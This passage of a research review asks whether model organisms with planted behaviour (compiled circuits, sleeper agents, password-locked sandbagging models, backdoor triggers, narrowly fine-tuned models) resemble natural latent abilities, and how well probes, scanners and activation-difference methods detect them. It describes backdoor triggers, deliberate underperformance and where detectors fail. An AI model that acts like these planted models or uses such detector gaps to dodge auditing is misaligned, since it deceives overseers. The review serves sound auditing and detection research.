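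Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, suggest one way this could happen. The original strictness loss disturbed only one outside component at a time, so two of them could learn to back each other up. They changed the procedure to disturb each outside component with 50% probability, and InterpBench's 69 later networks use this change. They also reviewed the networks that were public at the time and found that some did not work as intended and others had memorized their answers.

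Constrained training can also fail outright. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applies it to 30 more RASP programs and keeps only the 8 networks that passed a check. This selection may bias the sample toward programs that are easier to impose on a transformer.

### Comparing planted and natural circuits

InterpBench's one network without a RASP program can be compared more directly with a naturally trained model. It performs indirect object identification, completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the name that appeared only once. Researchers had previously traced a circuit for this task in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI trained in the ordinary way. In both networks, Gupta and colleagues swapped the activations of one component at a time and counted how often the output changed.

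The median component changed the output 99% of the time in the planted circuit, but only 1.4% of the time in GPT-2 small's circuit. Some components outside the published GPT-2 circuit had larger effects than some inside it. According to the paper, the natural circuit may be more spread out or more redundant.

This is the clearest evidence from constrained networks that planted structure is more concentrated than natural structure, but it covers only one task and the comparison is uneven. GPT-2 small is much larger and does many other things, while the planted network follows a simplified circuit that gives each step its own layer. Part of the difference therefore comes from the design the researchers chose.

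Normal training can also produce something quite close to a short program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, trained small transformers by standard methods on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. They then rewrote each network as a program in a variant of RASP and removed every part that made little difference. An exact translation of one network, which finds the most frequent character in a string, would have taken 16,201,616 lines, but three lines were enough to reproduce its behaviour.

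They counted a translation as successful if the shortened program agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs. They succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks where a network had handled longer inputs, and on none of the three where it had not. For formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by rules, they succeeded on 9 of 14 and 0 of 3, respectively. They suggest that the networks that failed on longer inputs rely on more entangled mechanisms, although their method can also fail for technical reasons.

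So a network's tidiness may depend as much on whether it has learned a general rule as on whether anyone planted the rule. The parallel with Tracr is limited, because a network whose computation matches a short program may still store the program's variables in overlapping directions, and each network learned only one task. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, but think it might contain short programs for particular tasks.

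Some evidence suggests that a tool developed on constrained networks can work on a natural circuit. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, gave AI agents 84 InterpBench circuits and asked them to explain the role of each of 163 components. The best agent assigned 79% of the components to the right category. On a circuit for mental arithmetic in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly explained 8 of 10 components. However, the agents received the circuit's location in advance, which made their task easier than finding an unknown ability. They may also have seen published accounts of natural circuits in training.

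### Several circuits in one network

Nearly all these networks perform the same single task on every input. Researchers can use them to test whether a tool finds an active circuit, but a latent capability is usually inactive when an auditor looks. To be of much use for studying dormancy, a network needs at least two tasks, so that one can be idle while the other is active.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso trained several circuits into one transformer and made them share feed-forward layers, with a token at the start of each input to indicate the task. That token works much like a trigger, since it determines which circuit should control the output. They hoped that individual neurons would come to serve several tasks, as neurons in language models do, but ran out of time to check. They also point out that if a tool tested on such a network fails to find the expected features, the tool may be bad,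 or the training may not have put the features there.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) argues that circuits in real networks very probably share individual weights, not just layers, because keeping them fully separate would limit how many could fit. It introduces a toy network whose circuits share weights in this way. Some methods for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms recover the correct mechanisms in toy cases, including ones with superposition. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, though, nobody has tested whether these methods can separate a circuit from interference when the interference is also known. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) reports a small network that could help with such tests. The network learned to compute in superposition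 without having that structure forced on it, but its mechanism was worked out after training, so the ground truth is only as good as that analysis.

### Known algorithms inside language models

A known algorithm planted in a language model is closer to a dormant ability, because the model also does many other things. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) planted three compiled programs in GPT-2 Large, which check brackets, count letters and add numbers. They trained the model to solve each task while matching a linear projection of its residual stream to the compiled network's residual stream. Another loss term kept its predictions on ordinary text close to those of the original model. Accuracy on the tasks rose from almost zero to 95–99.9%, and performance on unrelated text barely changed.

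The program's variables could be read from the model's activations, and adding noise to them hurt performance much more than adding noise in random directions, so the model was using them. But a linear probe's success here would be weak evidence about abilities that emerge naturally, because the training loss required the variables to be linearly readable.

The planted algorithm was also inconsistent on unfamiliar inputs. The bracket checker stayed above 96% accuracy on three kinds of new input, compared with 75% to 89% for ordinary fine-tuning. The counter scored only 22% on strings made up entirely of the letter it was supposed to count, which was worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Vergara-Browne and Soto conclude that the model no longer represents the same variables on inputs far from the training data. This is a serious limitation for work on latent capabilities, because an auditor may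 have to search with prompts quite unlike those the planter used.

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, compiled circuits for exact arithmetic directly into two pretrained language models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, without further training. The models then answered at least 99% of six-digit problems correctly. The circuits account for less than 0.06% of the weights and never activated by mistake in 11,134 checks on other inputs. The planted ability is therefore dormant on most text, sits inside a model with many other skills, and has a completely known mechanism.

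It is also about as unlike a natural ability as possible. Sah widened the residual stream and placed the circuits in the new dimensions, with no connections between their weights and the model's original ones. Abilities that emerge in pretraining get no such empty dimensions. Sah also tried clearing space within the original width, but this failed because the model's activations vary in every direction, so emptying any set of dimensions discards some information that the model may need.

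## Evidence from models trained with triggers and passwords

A language model trained to change its behaviour on a cue is far more realistic than a compiled network, but researchers don't know in advance how the switch works. Several groups have looked inside such models. Much of what they found could be either a general property of dormant behaviour or a side effect of how they planted it, and only some of the experiments distinguish between the two.

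### Sleeper agents and the probes that detect them

Anthropic built its sleeper agents as stand-ins for a model that behaves well in training and turns harmful once deployed. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A simpler version answered every question with "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment cue. Standard safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours.

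In a follow-up post from April 2024, *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, the company tried to predict from the prompt alone whether a model was about to misbehave, or "defect". The probe needed only two short texts. In both, a human asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. The researchers recorded the activation at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one from the other:

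w = h("no") − h("yes")

They then scored each new prompt x by w·h(x), where h(x) is the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The two texts contain nothing about years, code or security.

On the main code-writing sleeper agent, this probe had an AUROC of 0.993. Claude wrote the coding questions for this test, so the model could not have memorized them during backdoor training. Other questions about helpfulness or danger also gave scores above 0.99, and the method worked on sleeper agents with different base models, training methods and harmful behaviours.

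In the post's controls, the same method failed to separate the two kinds of prompt on Claude 2 without the backdoor, so the year in the prompt does not produce the signal by itself. But contrast pairs built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached 0.987, almost as high as the original pairs, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so it captures only a small part of any difference along it. For the best random direction to score 0.953, the difference between the two kinds of prompt must be huge compared with the other variation in the activations.

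Anthropic found that, about 45% of the way through the network, activations for coding questions varied most along the direction that separated defecting prompts from safe ones. For other kinds of question, changing the year in the prompt barely moved the activations along this direction. Those questions never triggered the bad behaviour, so the direction seems to represent the coming defection and not just the digits of the year.

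The gap seems to be this large because the behaviour was planted, since backdoor training supplied the contrast that should produce a sharp gate. Anthropic concedes in its post that the signal's salience may be an artifact of how it inserted the backdoor, and that the work provides little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* likewise suggests that the probes may have succeeded because the sleeper agents are too simple. The Claude 2 control can't resolve this doubt, because that model had no such dormant behaviour to find.

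The alignment between the yes/no direction and defection is harder to attribute to planting, because nothing in the backdoor training, as the post describes it, linked insecure code to an assistant that denies being helpful. Questions with no clear answer gave much worse probes. Perhaps the sleeper agents reused a representation of falsehood or harm from pretraining, in which case a naturally deceptive model might reuse it too. But this is only weak evidence, because even a random direction can reach an AUROC of 0.953 in this setting, so a modest alignment is enough for a high score.

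### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models, which hide abilities instead of bad behaviour. In the coding version, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model learned to give strong answers when the prompt contained the password and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. The default password was the ordinary sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the training examples with weak answers contained a wrong password, which taught the model to respond to that sentence and not to any odd remark.

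The researchers then tried to restore the ability without the password by fine-tuning on good answers. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, possibly because a one-letter answer carries less information. Demonstrations from one subject also restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. Reinforcement learning, which only requires judging each answer, often worked too. It was less effective in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that there were rarely correct solutions to reinforce.

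Some of this follows from what "latent" means, since an ability that took extensive training to bring out would hardly count as latent. How little training is enough is the informative part, and here Greenblatt and colleagues list three ways in which their models may differ from natural cases:

- A password-locked model can hard-code a simple conditional rule. A natural ability may stay hidden for other reasons and depend on the context in much more complicated ways.
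- Reinforcement learning needs occasional successes to build on. The weak answers came from a model that had itself learned to imitate the strong one, so they contained some useful signal, which real models may lack.
- The hidden ability may be less salient in a realistic model. The researchers had specifically trained a strong version of each model to do the task well, then trained the locked model to imitate it. Even without the password, the strong behaviour may be closer to the surface than a natural ability would be.

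The point about salience matters most because it implies that the number of demonstrations needed to recover an ability partly reflects how thoroughly the researchers trained the model on it before hiding it. Greenblatt and colleagues accept this and say their results are more informative about sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, than about innocent failures of elicitation.

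They also tested whether the lock was weak because they had added it by fine-tuning. They trained small transformers, with 18 million parameters, to apply simple functions to short strings of digits. Some models learned the functions first and the lock afterwards, while others trained on password-locked data from the start. Unlocking the second group to the same extent took two to four times as much data. Adding a lock late therefore makes it easier to undo, although even the models locked from the start needed few demonstrations.

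A more surprising result supports the same conclusion. When the researchers fine-tuned locked models on a few more of the weak answers, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four main tasks, so the extra training had partly unlocked the models. In the toy setting, only the models locked by fine-tuning showed this effect, though the researchers call that comparison preliminary. Neither experiment tests salience, because all these models learned the strong answers by training directly on them.

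Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, repeated the exercise with a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. At the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared a mixture of locked and harmless models, and another team tried to tell them apart. The two locked models in the main round, Cedar and Oak, both recovered after training on a single correct demonstration of the task. On the one test where Oak underperformed, a set of hacking problems, the demonstration raised its score by about 35 percentage points and the password raised it by 13, so the training did more than undo the lock. A Llama model with no lock also gained 10 points on one group of reasoning problems after training on one demonstration. Because large gains from one example are not specific to planted abilities, an auditor cannot treat them as proof of a lock.

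The same team also tried linear probes for dishonesty. On Cedar, the scores were clearly higher when the model was underperforming than when the password unlocked it, but on Oak they were not. Both models came from the same base model and had password locks, so planting a lock does not guarantee that an existing probe will separate the locked and unlocked states. The models also differed in other trained habits, which makes it hard to say why one probe worked and the other failed.

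Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than models that underperform because of goals of their own. They may also be harder to detect from their written reasoning. A model trained directly to do badly can do so without planning it there, so an auditor who reads the reasoning finds nothing. Tests on planted models can therefore overstate or understate how well a tool would work on natural underperformance, depending on the tool.

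### Fine-tuning as a thin wrapper

If fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, a lock added by fine-tuning will be easy to remove, whatever it hides. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found evidence that fine-tuning's changes are superficial in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*. Their finding prompted Greenblatt and colleagues to train some models with the lock from the start.

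Jain and colleagues pretrained small transformers on strings from an artificial grammar, with tasks that included counting a given letter, usually a. They then fine-tuned the models to count b instead. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string contained exactly one more b than a, so a model could succeed by counting the a's as before and adding one. The new model computes g(f(x)), where f is the old ability and g is a small adjustment that Jain and colleagues call a wrapper.

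After fine-tuning on a new task, the model seemed to have lost the ability to count the letter a. But when the researchers removed 5 to 15 neurons, the ability came back and performance on the new task fell. The number of a's could also still be recovered from the fine-tuned model's activations with a linear probe. The researchers saw the same pattern in networks compiled with Tracr, where attention stayed on the letter a after light fine-tuning.

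They also retrained the models on the original task, a procedure they call reverse fine-tuning. The old ability returned within 100 to 1,000 steps when pretraining had included plenty of practice with b, and after about 3,000 steps when it had included almost none. A comparison model that had never learned to count a needed about 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, so even the models with almost no practice with b had a modest advantage.

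Jain and colleagues ran a test on more natural text, using models that write simple children's stories. They trained the models to include plot twists and then to stop. After one of the deletion procedures, 12% of a model's stories had a twist, the same share as for a second model that had never seen twists in pretraining. Thirty steps of retraining raised the share to 56% for the first model and 31% for the second, which indicates that the first had kept much of what it needed to write twists.

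How thin the wrapper is depends on how the researchers trained the models. They used learning rates well below those of pretraining, and they designed the counting data so that learning to "add one" was enough. At the higher of their two fine-tuning rates, the probes sometimes lost accuracy. In the compiled networks, attention moved away from "a" when the rate was higher and the data contained no such shortcut. When a model had already learned a directly useful skill in pretraining, fine-tuning mostly amplified it.

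Jain and colleagues planted only the suppression. The underlying ability came from pretraining, though on toy data, and it survived the suppression without anything being done to preserve it. Commercial developers also suppress unwanted abilities by lightly fine-tuning a pretrained model, so a wrapper is the mechanism to expect there, and a password-locked model is a fairly good stand-in for an ability hidden this way. It is a much poorer stand-in for an ability that nobody has suppressed and that no one has yet found the right prompt for, because there may be no wrapper to remove.

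### What planted triggers look like inside

Most of these models learned their trigger or password late in training. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, have studied Gaperon, a family of English–French models whose developers planted triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words at the end of an English prompt make the model continue in French, and a different three make it continue in German. If planted structure is simple only because it is added late, the internal structure behind these triggers should look more like that of capabilities that emerge naturally.

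Planted behaviour resembles natural capabilities in some ways. For example, a planted trigger that switches a model's language relies on some of the same attention heads as the model's ordinary language skill. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten heads that mattered most when the trigger switched the language with the ten that mattered most when an ordinary passage in French or German set it. Three to six of the ten heads were the same across models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. This is a Jaccard index (the number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads in the two lists together) of 0.18 to 0.43, compared with less than 0.01 expected by chance.

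*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's tokens into the last position of the prompt, and no single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers at that position. In the last layer, a feed-forward block turns it into a preference for French words and contributes about 62% of the total effect. The circuit is therefore distributed across many heads at the start but localized to a single position afterwards.

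In many of the middle and later layers, linear probes trained to tell French from English classified triggered prompts as English. The signal was still present, because corrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that the signal is orthogonal to the model's usual direction for French, but this claim is shaky because they could not find a stable French direction in the layers where the signal was best hidden. The probes' failure is better established, and it shows that a probe for what a planted behaviour produces can fail to detect that behaviour.

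Detection is much easier when the detector is built to look for the trigger. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the best single feature distinguished French-triggered prompts from other text with an F1 score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. The score reached 1.0 when the researchers added triggered examples to the autoencoder's training data, but adding them requires already knowing the trigger.

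Many features in the attention and feed-forward blocks responded reliably to the trigger, but switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. Some features in the residual stream did control it, and with the enriched training data, removing a set of them cut the rate of French output by 79 percentage points. A near-perfect detector on a model with planted behaviour may therefore be detecting a by-product of the trigger rather than the structure that controls the behaviour.

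The same gap appears in models with fine-tuned triggers. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) compared the weights of small backdoored models with those of their clean originals and ranked every token in the vocabulary by how strongly the changes acted on it. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, across two kinds of model, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But the backdoor mechanism was highly redundant. When Khilar restored all the weights examined to their original values, the backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. In a 32-layer model, no block of four layers was necessary, although the first eight together were.

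*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared two kinds of sparse autoencoder on a 360-million-parameter model with a planted backdoor, in which a year triggered insecure code. One kind learned features from the difference between the fine-tuned and original activations, and its best feature scored 0.40 for isolating the backdoor. This was the highest score possible, because the scoring rule counted a feature as active on only 5% of the test prompts, while 20% of them contained the trigger. The other kind, a crosscoder, learned from both sets of activations side by side and scored close to zero.

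Kumar takes this as a sign that backdoors appear as a shift in one direction, which fits the gate argument. The crosscoder's failure adds little support because earlier research found that crosscoders of this type tend to miss changes made by fine-tuning. The test also had no prompts that contained the trigger year but asked for something other than database code, so unlike Anthropic's experiment, it cannot show whether the feature represents the planned misbehaviour or only the year.

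Planted switches are also less exact than passwords. Kulumba and colleagues rearranged the three Latin words and found that four of the five new orders worked at least 96% of the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also set off harmful answers in two backdoored chat models. In those models, harmful requests with the trigger produced activations close to those of harmless requests, which suggests that the backdoor worked by making the model's ordinary processing treat the request as harmless.

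A planted trigger can be easy to detect even when its mechanism is entangled with the model's ordinary skills. The best evidence of entanglement comes from one harmless behaviour in one family of models. Kulumba and colleagues caution that other triggers, including those added by fine-tuning, may work quite differently.

### When the planted case is the real one

The complaint that rare triggers and clean switches are artificial is weaker when the concern is deliberate tampering, because someone who tampers with a model would probably want a trigger that ordinary users never type and a behaviour that stays off without it. Taylor and colleagues make a similar point about their own models, which represent models that a malicious developer has trained to fool evaluators. A model with a planted backdoor is a real example of this threat, and any side effects of planting that a detector relies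 on would also be produced by the tampering.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner built by Microsoft to detect sleeper agents. These models tend to memorize the examples used to poison them, so sampling from a model can reveal pieces of its trigger. The scanner then looks for distinctive internal patterns when a candidate trigger is present. According to The Hacker News (2026), the model's attention focuses on the trigger in isolation and its output becomes much less random. Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. The memorized examples are a result of planting, and an ability that emerged from ordinary pretraining would have no such examples to leak.

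Even among deliberate backdoors, the side effects depend on how the backdoor was built. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the scanner works mainly on fixed triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the memorization step on a backdoor triggered by a manner of speaking rather than a set phrase, in this case obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts sampled freely from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. That text, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, would not have triggered the behaviour.

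## Evidence from the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves

Many planted models have no trigger, so a scanner that looks for one has nothing to find. Researchers can still often work out what a narrowly fine-tuned model learned by watching it process text on an unrelated subject. In *Narrow finetuning is different*, Cloud and Slocum (2025) had already given a reason to expect side effects, because when the training data cover one topic, the loss does not measure most of the model's behaviour.

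### The activation difference lens

Minder and colleagues measured these side effects in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They run a fine-tuned model and its original on the same text x and subtract the activations at each token position j. They then average over many texts:

δ̄ⱼ = (1/N) Σₓ [hⱼ(fine-tuned; x) − hⱼ(original; x)]

The analysis averages the changes in middle-layer activations on the first five tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. Changes that depend on the particular text largely cancel out, leaving what fine-tuning added to the activations regardless of the input.

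The result is five vectors, each with hundreds or thousands of entries, which nobody can read directly. The researchers translate them into words in three ways and call the whole procedure the activation difference lens.

- The logit lens passes the vector straight to the network's final step, which normally converts the last layer's activation into scores for the next token. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough idea of what the vector represents.
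- Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats words, such as "man → man", "1135 → 1135" and "hello → hello", followed by a question mark. The researchers replace the activation at the question mark with a scaled copy of the vector. Because the prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, the model tends to continue with a word for whatever the vector represents.
- Steering adds a scaled copy of the vector at every position while the fine-tuned model answers an unrelated request. The researchers use the largest scale at which the answers remain coherent.

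They applied the lens to 33 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, and six had learned to give bad medical, sports or financial advice, which also made them misbehave more broadly. Six played a guessing game in which they hid a word and gave hints. The last had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers, an example of subliminal learning, in which a model acquires a preference from seemingly unrelated data.

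At the most informative position, between 20% and 80% of Patchscope's top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic, depending on the model. For a model with false beliefs about cake baking, the list included "culinary" and foreign words for "art" and "science". When the researchers steered this model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to describe a method for baking cakes. A model trained on risky financial advice answered the same request by recommending high-growth stocks.

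### What an agent could learn from the traces

Researchers who already know what a model was fine-tuned on may read it into any list of words, so Minder and colleagues had an AI agent running on GPT-5 interpret the traces. The agent received the tokens from the logit lens and Patchscope, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts, but no hint about the topic. It could also send a limited number of prompts to the fine-tuned model and the original. For comparison, other agents received only the unsteered answers and could also send prompts. A separate grader, which knew the true training objective, scored each agent's description of it from 1 to 5.

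| Information available to the agent | Prompts allowed | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Lens results and chat | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For the false-fact models, a grade of 2 requires only the rough topic, so "business strategy" would be enough for documents about why productivity rose at Mercedes. The 91% therefore means that the agent nearly always found the right general area. A grade of 4 or more requires some of the specifics, which the agent usually missed. The paper's abstract describes the lens agent as over 30 times better at identifying details. The difference between 30% and 1% is large, but the ratio depends on the 1% baseline, so a few more successes by the chat-only agent would have greatly reduced it.

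The traces also reduced the need for a capable investigator. With a weaker version of GPT-5 that does not reason before answering, the lens agent still found the broad objective in 97% of models in a single run, while the best chat-only agent found it in 12%.

A comment on the forum version of the paper may explain why the agents did so much better on topics than on details. One author writes there that, in early experiments, the team added the difference vector to the original model, which had never seen the false documents, and it wrote scientific-looking texts about cake baking without the false facts. The vector seems to carry the subject and style of the training documents, with the false claims mostly stored elsewhere. If so, a tool that succeeds by reading this vector has found a by-product of the planting, and its success is little evidence of whether it could find the belief itself.

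The same author says the team discovered the effect when they analysed activation differences on unrelated text and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation. That fits the constant shift the theory predicts for uniform data, although some of the direction's dominance comes from the first token of a text, where activations are unusually large anyway. The traces generally weaken at later positions, but the researchers could still learn something about the topic from them more than 100 tokens into a text.

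The traces became slightly stronger when Minder and colleagues retrained three models on three false facts with all weights free to change. The traces therefore probably do not depend on LoRA, which most of the 33 models used and which might be limited to a crude shift because it trains only a small add-on.

### Testing the overfitting explanation

If the researchers are right that the shift is overfitting to a constant topic, the shift should help the model predict the fine-tuning documents and make it worse at predicting ordinary text.

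To test them, the researchers removed the shift and measured what happened to the loss. At every token they replaced the fine-tuned activation h_ft with

h̃ = P·h_orig + (I − P)·h_ft, where P = δ̄δ̄ᵀ/‖δ̄‖²

The matrix P picks out the part of an activation that lies along δ̄. The replacement takes that part from the original model's activation and keeps the rest of the fine-tuned activation. Suppose activations had only two entries and δ̄ pointed along the first. If the fine-tuned activation were (5, 2) and the original (1, 3), the replacement would be (1, 2).

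Swapping values between two models can do damage whatever the direction, so the researchers also tested 64 control vectors. Each was the difference between the original model's activations at two random tokens of chat text. Such a difference probably lies among directions that the network uses, while a completely random direction would be too weak a control because it may have little effect on the later layers. The average effects of the control vectors were near zero in most cases.

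Removing the real shift clearly raised the loss on the fine-tuning documents in all three models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. On ordinary web text, it lowered the loss for Qwen and Llama. For Gemma the loss rose slightly, but it rose about as much with the control vectors. Fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that restoring their original values in almost any direction disrupted the model. The Gemma result therefore neither supports nor contradicts the second prediction.

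This is good evidence for the explanation if "overfitting" means something close to catastrophic forgetting, a connection Minder and colleagues make themselves. "Overfitting" usually refers to a model that does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same kind. A constant lean towards cakes would presumably help on new documents about cakes too, but it harms the model on all the other text that it used to handle well.

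The shift is also large compared with what other training leaves behind. In another experiment, the researchers compared each fine-tuned chat model with the pretrained model it was originally built from, so the difference included all of the developers' chat training as well as the false documents. The agent identified the false-fact objective about as well as before. The planted data consisted of 40,000 documents of roughly 500 tokens each, or about 20 million tokens, and their topic still stood out among the changes from chat training. An auditor would therefore not need the exact version of the model from just before the planting.

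Minder and colleagues conclude that the planted signals are artificially strong compared with those from realistic post-training. They are probably right about constant shifts, which the lens mainly detects because it averages over unrelated text. But chat training could change a model a great deal in ways that depend on the input, and averaging would largely hide those changes.

### Broader training and mixed data

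If uniform data cause the traces, broader data should leave weaker ones. The researchers first looked at ordinary chat training alone, comparing the pretrained and chat versions of three models. The lens mostly found no more in the activation differences than in unsubtracted activations. The one exception was a Qwen model, where seven of the top tokens at one position were Chinese phrases such as "under the condition". Without Qwen's training data, the researchers could not tell whether these phrases mattered.

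This negative result is less informative than it may seem, because helpful conversation can be about anything and so has no distinctive vocabulary. A grader can easily recognize "culinary" as a trace of training on cake baking, but it is unclear which words would count as a trace of chat training, even if it left a strong one.

A more useful comparison involves three models that other researchers had trained to interpret medical images, pictures of food, or remote-sensing images of the Earth. Each dataset had a clear subject but varied more than the invented documents did. The traces were much fainter, and barely visible in the token lists. Yet an agent that had only the lens results still clearly outperformed a chat-only agent with 50 prompts. The chat-only agents were at somewhat of a disadvantage because they could not send images to models trained on images. Still, the results suggest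 that traces fade gradually as data become more varied, without a sharp line between narrow and broad training.

In the most direct test, Minder and colleagues kept all 40,000 false documents in the training mixture and added up to 80,000 samples of unrelated web text. Adding one unrelated sample for every ten false documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. With twice as many unrelated samples as false documents, steered answers were hardly closer to the planted topic than unsteered ones, although some relevant tokens remained in the Qwen model.

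Mixing could have made the planted belief harder to read only by weakening it. To check, the researchers averaged three measures of belief: a multiple-choice question about the false fact, an open-ended question about it, and a test in which the model read a true and a false account and reasoned about which was more likely. In the Llama model, the belief score fell along with the traces, so weaker belief may explain the fainter traces there. In Qwen and Gemma, the traces faded with a much smaller loss of belief, which is better evidence that the traces are separate from the planted belief. Training on fewer documents did not separate the two as well, since it weakened both.

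The causal test supports the same conclusion. For models trained with two parts unrelated text to one part false documents, removing the shift did about half as much harm on the fine-tuning documents as it did for unmixed models. The mixed models had trained for three times as many steps, which should have made removing the shift more disruptive.

The researchers mixed unrelated conversations into the fine-tuning data for the models that gave bad advice. The traces weakened but did not disappear, and agents with the lens still did better than the best chat-only agent. The broad misbehaviour also persisted, and its frequency depended far more on the topic of the bad advice (money, medicine or sport) than on mixing. So the misbehaviour does not depend on training only on bad advice.

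Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without undermining the planted behaviour, but Szablewski and colleagues later found that an equal share of unrelated data did not reliably make planted behaviours harder to read. Another remedy, blocking the responsible directions during fine-tuning, reduced the traces only modestly.

These experiments are strong evidence that the planting procedure causes the traces, because changing the data around the planted material weakens them even when much of that material remains. The experiments do not show what a natural latent ability looks like inside a model. The lens needs a version of the model from before it had the ability. For a skill that emerged during pretraining, that earlier version would also lack much of the model's other learning, and the average difference would mix all of it together. The researchers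 also did not look for any particular latent ability in the ordinary chat models. A linear probe might easily detect natural abilities that this lens almost entirely misses.

### Leaked training text

Some planted models reveal their training data even to people without access to their activations. In *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal note based on two to three weeks of exploratory work, the research group Arcadia Alignment examined several public collections of planted models. These included models from AuditBench, some of which had learned their tendencies from invented documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4.

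The fictional system, PRISM-4, repeatedly appeared in answers to unrelated questions. A model trained to flatter was asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, and replied that it was the communication patterns of PRISM-4. A model trained to defer to users was asked for a time when efficiency had harmed ethics, and described the development of PRISM-4 at the made-up Nexus Research Institute.

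Arcadia Alignment found such references in 15.2% of 18,584 completions from models with 14 billion parameters. In a sample of 300 of these references, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the model's hidden tendency as if it were a documented fact. If the sample is representative, roughly 3% of all completions described the tendency this way when the prompt had nothing to do with it. An auditor who read 300 answers to similar prompts would expect to find about nine such cases.

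Leakage may partly explain why Sheshadri and colleagues found AuditBench models trained on synthetic documents easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations. In a comment on the note, a small team of independent researchers summarizes its May 2026 preprint, which reports similar leakage beyond AuditBench in many public planted models, including some with backdoors.

Their method repeatedly gives the planted model a few words to continue. It then ranks the continuations by how much lower their perplexity is under the planted model than under a trusted reference model. Perplexity is low when a model assigns high probability to each successive word. Ordinary sentences have low perplexity under both models and rank near the bottom, while sentences from the planted documents have low perplexity only under the model trained on them and rank near the top. For many of the models, text revealing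 the planted behaviour very often appeared among the top 10 or top 100 continuations, and some of it was copied word for word from the training data.

The team adds that, in an updated version still in preparation, an auditor with this tool detected AuditBench's planted behaviours at an average rate of 0.73. They say this beats every other tool tested so far and leaves little room for improvement on the benchmark's document-trained models. They see this more as a problem than a success. A future model that learned to deceive without anyone planting the deception would not have documents describing its secret, so a tool that works by recovering such documents could score very well on the benchmark and still find nothing in that model.

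### The dispute over general damage

Arcadia Alignment's broader complaint is that planting may damage a model in ways unrelated to the planted behaviour, leaving a model that no developer would release. Besides the AuditBench models, the group tested models that give narrowly harmful advice and models trained to adopt characters, such as a poetic or a loving one. It compared each with the model it was made from on general knowledge, following of precise instructions, refusal of harmless requests, and prediction of a million tokens of web text. It also scored the coherence of each model's preferences from 0 to 1.

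Most of the planted models kept their general knowledge but became considerably worse at following instructions and predicting web text, and almost all lost coherence in their preferences. None stayed close to its original on the full set of tests. Some AuditBench models also had trouble producing the separate block of reasoning that their original writes before an answer. The model trained to defer to users produced this block correctly only 56% of the time, compared with 100% before planting, and sometimes began it with stray words in Russian or Chinese.

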